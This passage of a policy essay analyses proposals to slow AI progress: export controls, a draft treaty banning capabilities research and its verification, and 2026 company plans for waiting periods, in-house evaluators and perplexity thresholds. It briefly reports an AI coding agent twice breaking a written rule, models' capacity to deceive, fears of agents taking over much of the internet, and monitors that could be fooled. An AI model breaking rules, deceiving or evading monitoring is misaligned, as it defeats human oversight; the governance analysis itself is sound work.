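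The government has more control over people who accept secrecy. It can require its employees and contractors to submit writing for approval, and it can issue secrecy orders on patent applications that would harm national security if published. It might offer AI companies contracts or access to public data centres on condition that they keep certain methods secret, but this would work only with companies that wanted the offer. Governments elsewhere face their own legal limits. For example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects scientific research.

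### Export controls and published research

American export controls mostly avoid this conflict because the Commerce Department's rules generally exclude published information and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, such as a journal paper or code on a public website. The rules also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. A 1985 presidential directive supports the same policy by providing that the government should use classification if it needs to restrict federally funded fundamental research.

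A researcher can lose the fundamental research exemption from export controls by accepting limits on publication, for instance from a company that wants to keep the results secret. Most of a frontier developer's secret methods would therefore not be exempt. The government could put these methods on a control list and require a licence to send them abroad or to share them with many foreign employees inside the United States, which the rules also treat as an export. Because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, restricting what they can share with these employees could slow their work considerably.

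In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of weights for the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It covered finished models, so it would have done little to restrict training methods. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Because export controls exempt published work, officials can control the export of a new method only while the company keeps it secret. If the company publishes the method, rivals everywhere can use it. Strict controls could even give a company a reason to publish.

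A government can try to intervene before publication. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu teams, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. In the United States, requiring an export licence for an AI paper would probably bring back the question of when the government can make a researcher ask permission to publish, which the Bernstein case left open.

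## A direct ban on some AI research and how it would be checked

None of the main AI laws forbids capabilities research. The most detailed proposal to forbid some of it is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which also contains the limits on chips and training runs. The United States and China would lead the agreement at first, and other countries would join them. Article VIII lists the research the agreement would restrict, and Article IX sets out how governments would check compliance.

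Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons why limits on compute would not last without research restrictions. Steady algorithmic progress would keep forcing the limits down, a sudden advance like the transformer could undermine them with little warning, and an approach other than today's neural networks might need far fewer chips.

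The argument from steady progress has the most evidence. The argument from new approaches is the most speculative, but it concerns the research that would be hardest to stop, because a few people with ordinary computers could do it.

### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII restricts four kinds of work. The broadest is improving the methods for training general-purpose AI, if the improvement would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. The others are developing methods of training outside monitored sites or below the compute thresholds, advancing the manufacture of AI chips, and designing better AI chips. Chip research matters because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is easier to hide. New ways of making chips could also end chip production's dependence on a few factories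 that inspectors can watch.

Research on particular applications would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities, so a model that finds tumours in scans would be allowed. The draft encourages work in areas such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

The article restricts only significant or dramatic improvements, but Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A method that saves 1% of training compute would therefore be legal under the article but banned under the commentary. Small savings add up, so negotiators couldn't treat them as harmless, but banning them all would restrict a great deal of routine engineering.

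A division of the agreement's technical body, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into controlled and banned work. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The draft lists so many activities because a project can cross borders. A company in one country might employ a researcher in another who operates chips in a third, and each government would be responsible for its part.

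The same division would interpret the boundaries and answer questions from researchers who weren't sure whether their work was legal. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move a boundary immediately for 30 days, as with the compute limits. This would let the coalition respond quickly to an unexpected discovery, but a project could become illegal while people were working on it.

### Agencies, interviews and auditors

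Under Article IX, each country would have a national agency enforce the ban. The agency would stay in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas and explain the rules to them. It would also penalise violations and run a secure channel for people who made a restricted discovery by accident. Scher and colleagues expect penalties might need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

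Governments could start more gently, by restricting funding and publication. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so Scher and colleagues think making this work socially unacceptable would have a large effect. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the agreement might need similar help.

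To check each other's compliance, the United States and China could interview people who had done restricted research or now worked in a related field. Officials from the researcher's own country could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. The two governments could also track where these people worked, and place auditors in former AI laboratories and in organisations whose legal projects closely resembled banned ones.

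All of this is practical only because the relevant people probably number in the tens of thousands. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, but he warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that governments could track key researchers with existing technology, but that monitoring researchers' computers and defining which algorithmic research to ban would still take significant effort.

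If a country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection under Article X, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives a suspected country no right to refuse, though Scher notes that no member has ever used the procedure. Under the draft, both powers would also run their own intelligence efforts alongside the shared inspections, which partly makes up for the veto.

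### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's June 2026 catalogue of ways to check a research ban begins with who might break it. A state could run a secret project with professional security and perhaps its own hidden data centre. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be highly skilled, but inspectors would know about it and it would usually obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue for ideological reasons. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach.

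Inspectors checking a known company mainly need access, but they have to find a secret project before they can check it. Scher therefore groups his 28 mechanisms by what they target. The table gives some examples.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Example | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers | The US securities regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Governments may see it as paying their citizens to betray them |
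| | | Lie detectors | All CIA and NSA staff take polygraph tests | Scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI systems that review all code | Programmers already use AI to look for bugs | Inspectors must know that the review covers the right code and that nobody has fooled the reviewer |
| | | Signed statements from several employees | American executives certify their company's accounts | Ineffective against a highly competent violator |
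| Declared chips | 5 | Screening what people ask AI models to do | AI companies already screen for some prohibited uses | Gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all relevant chips |
| | | Chips that run only approved models | Digital locks on films and software | The locks have a poor record |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping existing methods secret | Nuclear secrecy | Important ideas can be small and hard to protect |
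| | | Keeping AI systems that can do research from spreading | Export controls on hacking software since 2013 | Company security probably couldn't stop a well-resourced state |

Five of the 28 measures aren't verification in the usual sense. One is for world leaders to say publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. Scher includes these measures because they would give other countries more reason to believe a government was complying.

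He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations he prefers automated review, which could report a violation without showing inspectors the rest of a company's code. He also thinks it is very valuable to check the code for large training runs on monitored chips. Anyone using a banned discovery in a large model would need a lot of computing power, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

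That check covers only chips that inspectors know about. Scher concludes that data centres hidden from inspectors are the hardest problem, because a secret project could use them to run experiments and AI systems that help with the research. Investigators can also look for the skilled people the research still needs, but they would have only the chips to look for if AI systems could do the work alone.

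In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the agreement, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the agreement's weak points. He said his approach was to throw many methods at the problem and hope that it works. He was especially worried that the United States and China might each keep back some chips and some of their best scientists in case the other did the same. The 2026 catalogue is more systematic, but Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

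### How much research might continue

Even a ban that some people broke could slow progress a great deal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its former level. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would leave a field whose results nobody could legally sell. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the ban.

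A rough calculation shows what such a fall might be worth. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 16 H100s will be able to do in about eight years what takes 100,000 today. Suppose that only a share *s* of the research effort continues. If progress slows in proportion, then

years = 8 / s

Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers would drop their least promising projects first and would duplicate one another's work less. If the pace instead falls with the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for research compute, then

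years = 8 / √s

| Effort that continues | Years if progress slows in proportion | Years if it slows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 80 | 25 |
| 1% | 800 | 80 |

On either assumption, the ban turns a delay of years into one of decades, which limits on compute alone might not achieve. But these figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they depend on progress being steady and all effort being equally productive. One discovery as large as the transformer could remove years of the delay at once. The research that survived a ban might be concentrated in a few well-funded state projects, which could achieve more than their share of the effort would suggest. And if AI systems did the research, the number of people still willing to do it would matter much less.

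### One discovery, followed through the system

Suppose five university researchers are using eight H100s to train a model that reads X-rays. Their project is legal, and their cluster is half the size at which monitoring would begin. While trying to save computing time, they find a change to the training method that cuts compute by two thirds. They try it on a small language model and it works there too, so they now have a way to train general-purpose AI with less compute.

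Nobody outside the group would have had much reason to expect this. If the national agency had decided that medical imaging was close to a restricted area, it might have asked the researchers to register their plans, but those plans would have described an X-ray project. As Scher acknowledges, it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

The agency should learn of the discovery from the researchers' report through the secure channel. It would share the report with the international division, which would decide whether the method was controlled or banned. If it was banned, the researchers could not publish, teach or develop it. The technical body would also have to consider whether the limits on training were still low enough.

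This step depends heavily on the researchers' honesty. Those who report themselves might be giving up the best result of their careers, and Article IX doesn't guarantee that they will escape punishment. An agency that wanted such reports would probably have to offer immunity, and perhaps money or private recognition.

If the group stayed silent, a student or colleague might report it, and the draft would protect that person from retaliation. An interviewer might also learn of the method, but only if someone had chosen to interview the group. If the researchers submitted a paper, reviewers could stop it before publication only if the group was already on a list of high-risk researchers. Otherwise the agency would probably learn of the method at the same time as everyone else. It could then punish the researchers, and the coalition could lower its limits, but readers would already know the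 method.

The next chance to detect the method would come if a company wanted to use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would compare the company's code with the list of approved techniques, find that the method wasn't on the list, and refuse permission. They would also want to know where the method came from. Nobody would check the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

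If officials never learned of the discovery, every compute limit would become three times looser for anyone who had the method. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but with the method it could produce an equally capable model in eight months. The draft lets the technical body test for unexplained improvements only in models that developers have declared. Models above the approval threshold would already have passed the code check, so they are the least likely to have been trained with the method.

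At a normal rate of threefold a year, the secret would set the coalition back by one year of algorithmic progress. An agreement could survive a few such failures over several decades, but not one every year.

### The benefits people would lose

A ban would delay any benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues accept this and also expect costs for industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that specialised research would continue. But some illnesses might be curable only with the help of a more capable general system, and people with those illnesses would have to wait.

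The ban would also be harder to adopt than earlier ones because more money is at stake. In his talk, Scher put the market for ozone-destroying chemicals at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, and the value of Nvidia's shares in 2025 at $4 trillion. Market size and share value are different measures, but the second figure is about 400 times the first.

Whether the benefits are worth giving up depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could care about safety and still reasonably disagree. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, takes the danger seriously. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be slowing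 down, despite what people alive today would lose. But he is much less sure that the restraints governments could actually achieve would do more good than harm.

### Surveillance and the freedom to do research

Scher himself warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An agency that interviews scientists, monitors their computers and tracks their employers could easily start investigating their politics. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom, because if a company built and controlled it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They would limit the risk of abuse by defining the agencies' powers narrowly, making their work transparent and giving several countries control over it.

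Carlsmith doubts that the comparison always favours restraint. International limits tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and he thinks it unclear whether some forms of restraint would reduce or increase this danger. Under the draft, two governments could veto what the world's AI researchers study, and citizens of other countries would have almost no say.

The powers might also outlast the danger. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, building a nuclear plant is still legal, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers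 have had many years of success and other conditions are met, but they leave the details open. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place even if the other wanted to end it. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

For scientists, the prohibition on teaching and publishing is the most unusual part. In the United States it would face the same constitutional problems as any ban on publishing AI methods. Scher and colleagues hope a narrow ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI. Researchers could ask for a ruling in doubtful cases, but a cautious university might cancel a legal project rather than wait for one, especially if a mistake could mean prison. A ban could also push the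 work towards less scrupulous people, because the careful ones would stop first.

### Safety research under a ban

If a ban is meant to give safety researchers time, they need to be able to use it. Carlsmith thinks ensuring this is one of the hardest parts of designing any restraint, and that proposals to simply shut down AI development can fail to address it. The draft would let researchers keep studying existing models. Its technical body could also permit safety evaluations that break the usual limits on training, subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

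New alignment methods would be harder to accommodate. Training on human feedback began as alignment research but also made models much more useful, so a review division might well have restricted it. That would have kept companies from gaining a better product, but it would also have kept safety researchers from learning from the method's failures.

Carlsmith also hopes that AI systems will eventually do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to rely on that plan. The first systems able to help might not be aligned themselves and might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly. Building more capable systems to get better help would increase the danger.

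The two sides would probably agree more if they knew how much researchers can learn from today's models. A ban does little harm to safety research if researchers can solve the main problems by studying existing models. If the problems appear only in more capable systems, a ban prevents anyone from studying them directly, but also prevents the disaster that Scher and colleagues expect from building such systems too early. Carlsmith supports significant work on restraint but disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to give up technical research for it.

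### Countries that refuse

A country outside the agreement could continue banned research. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack facilities being used to develop superintelligence. A member that did this would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. According to MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), the agreement is meant to prevent wars over superintelligence by giving governments other ways to stop its development.

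Scher and colleagues concede that such pressure can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Military threats are also better suited to large data centres than to research. A few people developing a new method have no building obviously worth attacking, and killing scientists or bombing universities would be hard to reconcile with the draft's promise to minimise civilian harm. A country with good researchers and few chips isn't much of a threat today, but the threat grows as methods improve.

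Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably also be willing to enforce the rules on others. Carlsmith worries that restraint could unwisely give authoritarian governments an advantage. This problem would be most serious if democracies obeyed the ban while a rival secretly continued the research.

But he also argues that rivals may have less reason to cheat than people assume. In his example, each of two countries believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%. A country that expects its rival to race will want to race too. If it expects its rival to go slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that.

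If both governments think the danger is real, each wants to comply as long as it trusts the other to do so. Imperfect checks could then be enough, because they would only have to reassure each government that the other is complying. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary might race no matter what its rival did. Checks would have to be good enough to catch that government, and they are weakest for a ban on research.

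### Missing political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement. MIRI replies that governments often seem unwilling to adopt a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them willing. It suggests that the two countries begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They could then warn each other before large training runs and test ways of checking compliance, and only later restrict training and research.

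That gradual approach is more realistic than an immediate ban, but it takes time. In his talk, Scher feared that an agreement might come too late, after chips had spread further and AI systems had begun to do most of the research. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. He is more optimistic about national regulation than about international agreements, because governments can already regulate companies at home.

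People who want restraint also disagree about what to ask for. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate about the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend that pause itself, because people had signed the letter to show support for various other positions.

Distrust between countries makes agreement harder still. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A government that suspects that a pause serves a rival country's companies is unlikely to let that country's inspectors question its scientists.

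## Limits on using AI to build better AI

Capabilities research is hard to regulate largely because tens of thousands of people in many countries could do it, often with a few chips. Automated AI research, which AI systems carry out with little or no human help, would be easier to regulate. If AI systems did most of the work at a few companies, a government could slow research by limiting how those companies use their best models. In 2026, AI companies themselves began to propose such limits.

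### From researchers to data centres

An AI system that does research needs computing power to read papers, write code and interpret results, whereas human researchers can think about a new method for months without using a chip. A company that wants the equivalent of thousands of researchers has to run many copies of the system at once. The company can also log every instruction and every line of code. An inspector with access to those logs could see how much of a data centre was being used for AI research, and what the research was about.

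Large-scale automated research would therefore involve few actors and expensive, visible equipment, which would make it easier to regulate than research by people. But inspectors would still have to tell capabilities research from safety research. Companies would also have even stronger reasons to break the rules, because the first to fully automate its research might leave its rivals far behind.

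The main weakness of this approach is that people can copy a model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It would also fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A thief with that cluster could do far less research than a company running thousands of copies, but would be free of the company's restrictions. If a developer published the weights, anyone with such a cluster could do the same.

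Rules on automated research depend heavily on security. Anthropic has begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### How much of the research AI does already

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025. Fudan University adds that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since programmers can write long programs that achieve little.

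In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

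These figures describe who does the work, but a regulator also needs to know how much AI speeds it up. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Business Standard reports more cautiously that the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR named AI assistance as one factor. If algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, the thousandfold increase in the simple model of arrival would take 1.8 years instead of 2.6.

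Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI disagree about why AI progress has accelerated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) of Anthropic writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026, but attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes the footnote that gives this explanation. Limits on automated research would already slow progress considerably if Amodei is right, but would have little effect at first and more later if OpenAI is right.

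Automation works best where a program can evaluate the result. In October Anthropic said its model Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, without human input between rounds. Some of the designs were at least ten times more efficient than published ones, Business Standard reports. Much capabilities research can work the same way, because a program can measure whether a change to a training method improves a model's scores. A model's honesty is harder to measure with a program, so automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

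In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says he thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pre-training. According to Free Press Journal, he bases his concern on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year, and after it switched to a better model, important results began arriving one after another. He suggests that a similar run of results could come in pre-training as soon as 2027, since researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. The analogy is imperfect because a proof needs little equipment, while a training method may need an experiment on thousands of chips.

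Neither company's system can yet build its own successor without people. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the version without any human involvement "full" recursive self-improvement and wants a law to prevent it.

### What the companies have proposed

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The request is for the ability to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to use it could still sign. In a personal comment, Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence,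 warned that the effort would work only if it were international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further on September 12. He was worried by the recent acceleration and by the attack on Hugging Face in July, and thought that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult. Competition law often prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so they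 may need a government's permission to slow down together.

He also explained why he had changed his mind since the 2023 call for a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He now thinks current models provide a lot of evidence about how alignment fails, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument partly answers when a delay is most useful, although it assumes that current models have the same faults that dangerous ones will have.

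On November 30 Amodei published an outline for a federal law, and OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned. They argue that people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

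| | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| What they would limit | Training, internal use and release of frontier models, and the use of new models to build better ones | Progress beyond a series of capability thresholds |
| How to set the limits | An agency chooses capability levels | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
| What a company must show | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
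| Who enforces them | Government authorities | Not specified |

Amodei's outline would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Authorities could block any of these steps if the danger was unacceptable. This would go beyond current European and American laws, none of which requires a licence to train a model.

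UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies devote to improving capabilities, as a way to slow frontier AI development, but preferred to make progress conditional on safety. A compute limit would be easier to measure, but companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety work. A safety condition would require regulators to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, which researchers often can't do reliably.

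### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic is testing a waiting period on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use the model for security and safety research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. According to UA.News, Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it influences the design of the next one.

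He proposes that the law require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have narrow exemptions.

A simple calculation shows why a fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose that each model does all the research for its successor, and that the work can't start until the wait ends. Then

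days per generation = days of research + days of waiting

| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year | Days per generation if research takes 90 days | If it takes 30 days | If it takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No fixed limit | 90 | 30 | 7 |
| 14 days | 26 | 104 | 44 | 21 |
| 60 days | 6 | 150 | 90 | 67 |
| 90 days | 4 | 180 | 120 | 97 |

If a company produces a new generation every 90 days, adding a 14-day wait to each one slows progress by less than a seventh. If automation cut the research time to a week, the same wait would make each generation take three times as long. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, however fast its systems worked. In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the delay would be shorter than these figures as long as people still did much of the research.

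The rule limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves. A company could also divide a large improvement into several small ones, none of which would count as a much more capable model. Some developers may eventually train a model continuously, which would make it hard to say when training ends and the wait begins. A law would need to apply to the total improvement since the last wait, not only to the improvement over the previous version.

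The exemption for safety research is another loophole. A model might spend the 14 days writing tests for deception and, in the process, produce training data that also makes the next model more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capabilities work. The article reports that one of its author's AI coding agents twice broke a written rule set in capital letters, and concludes that a company's promise needs technical enforcement. Anthropic could provide some by blocking capabilities teams' access to the new model, but outsiders would still have to confirm that it had done so.

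Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. Global News attributes the difference to commercial pressure. That is probably right, and it fits Amodei's view that a law has to bind all the leading companies. He says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

### Delaying a large training run

Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

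Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. UA.News reports that Amodei, in a note to his essay, accepts that this research will recover some but by no means all of the lost time. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better training methods and then apply them in January. The delay is therefore a small example of the overhang problem. Stopping a large training run doesn't stop the search for better methods, though it does postpone testing them at full scale.

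The transfer of staff may slow capabilities research more than the delay itself, because it takes people away from small experiments, which a later start date does not. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. According to Global News, the company also used the delay to repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own computer systems.

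Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pre-training begin. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, filed on October 26. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes the company did move something. It adds that Anthropic released new versions of two models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay didn't interrupt its current products.

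Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) had the same argument. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that transferring researchers was costly, and a third expected a whistleblower to expose the claim if it was false. Neither the investors who saw the prospectus nor the public who saw the essay saw the training schedule.

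### Evaluators inside the companies

The most direct way to check such claims is to let outsiders work inside the company. Under Amodei's September plan, each frontier company would give a team from an organisation such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and in October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR.

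Amodei's reason is that the company otherwise chooses what to disclose. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages of safety reports, but Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with access to the training schedule could confirm the six-week delay. With access to the logs, an evaluator could check whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during the 14-day wait, and could examine work the company had classed as safety research.

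Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Banking supervision has often failed, which is partly why the comparison is useful. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. AI evaluators could have the same problem, especially if they depend on the company for access or hope to work there later. They also have less power than bank supervisors while the arrangement is voluntary, because the company can end it. Amodei would make evaluators' access a legal requirement, and authorities could act on what the evaluators found.

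### Perplexity as a limit on progress

A law that makes companies stop at a certain level of capability needs a way to measure the level. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen before and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

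log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The table's last column converts each figure into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

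| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Level below which OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | 0.80 | 45% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

These are small steps for such large differences in ability. Pachocki says that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and OpenAI may not be testing for it. A perplexity limit could therefore make a company stop and look for new abilities, but it wouldn't indicate which ones to look for.

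A perplexity threshold has an important advantage over a training compute threshold. Better methods let developers train stronger models with the same compute, but a perplexity threshold would still apply at the same level of prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator identified as working at METR calls perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure. Developers also measure prediction error throughout pre-training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit.

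According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes four caveats about perplexity as a measure. It doesn't correspond to any particular task that people care about, and nobody knows its lowest possible value. As models approach that value, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Laboratories' figures are also hard to compare, and the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

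An independent body could make perplexity figures easier to compare by testing every model on the same secret text. It would also have to score predictions per character, because companies split text into tokens differently and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. A more serious problem is that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. A company could stop pre-training just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on post-training, which has become a major source of new capabilities. That is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

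Perplexity is also an odd way to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were already worse than fairly small language models at predicting the next token, which is the skill perplexity measures. A regulator could use perplexity to compare models with each other, but would need different tests to compare a model with people.

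Altman and Brockman want companies to show that they can monitor a model before passing the first threshold. Developers now monitor reasoning models partly by reading the intermediate steps the models write out. Pachocki expects existing methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, and suggests requiring companies to develop a successor to this kind of monitoring before they continue. This condition is more concrete than a general promise of safety, but the companies would still have to agree on how well the new method must work.

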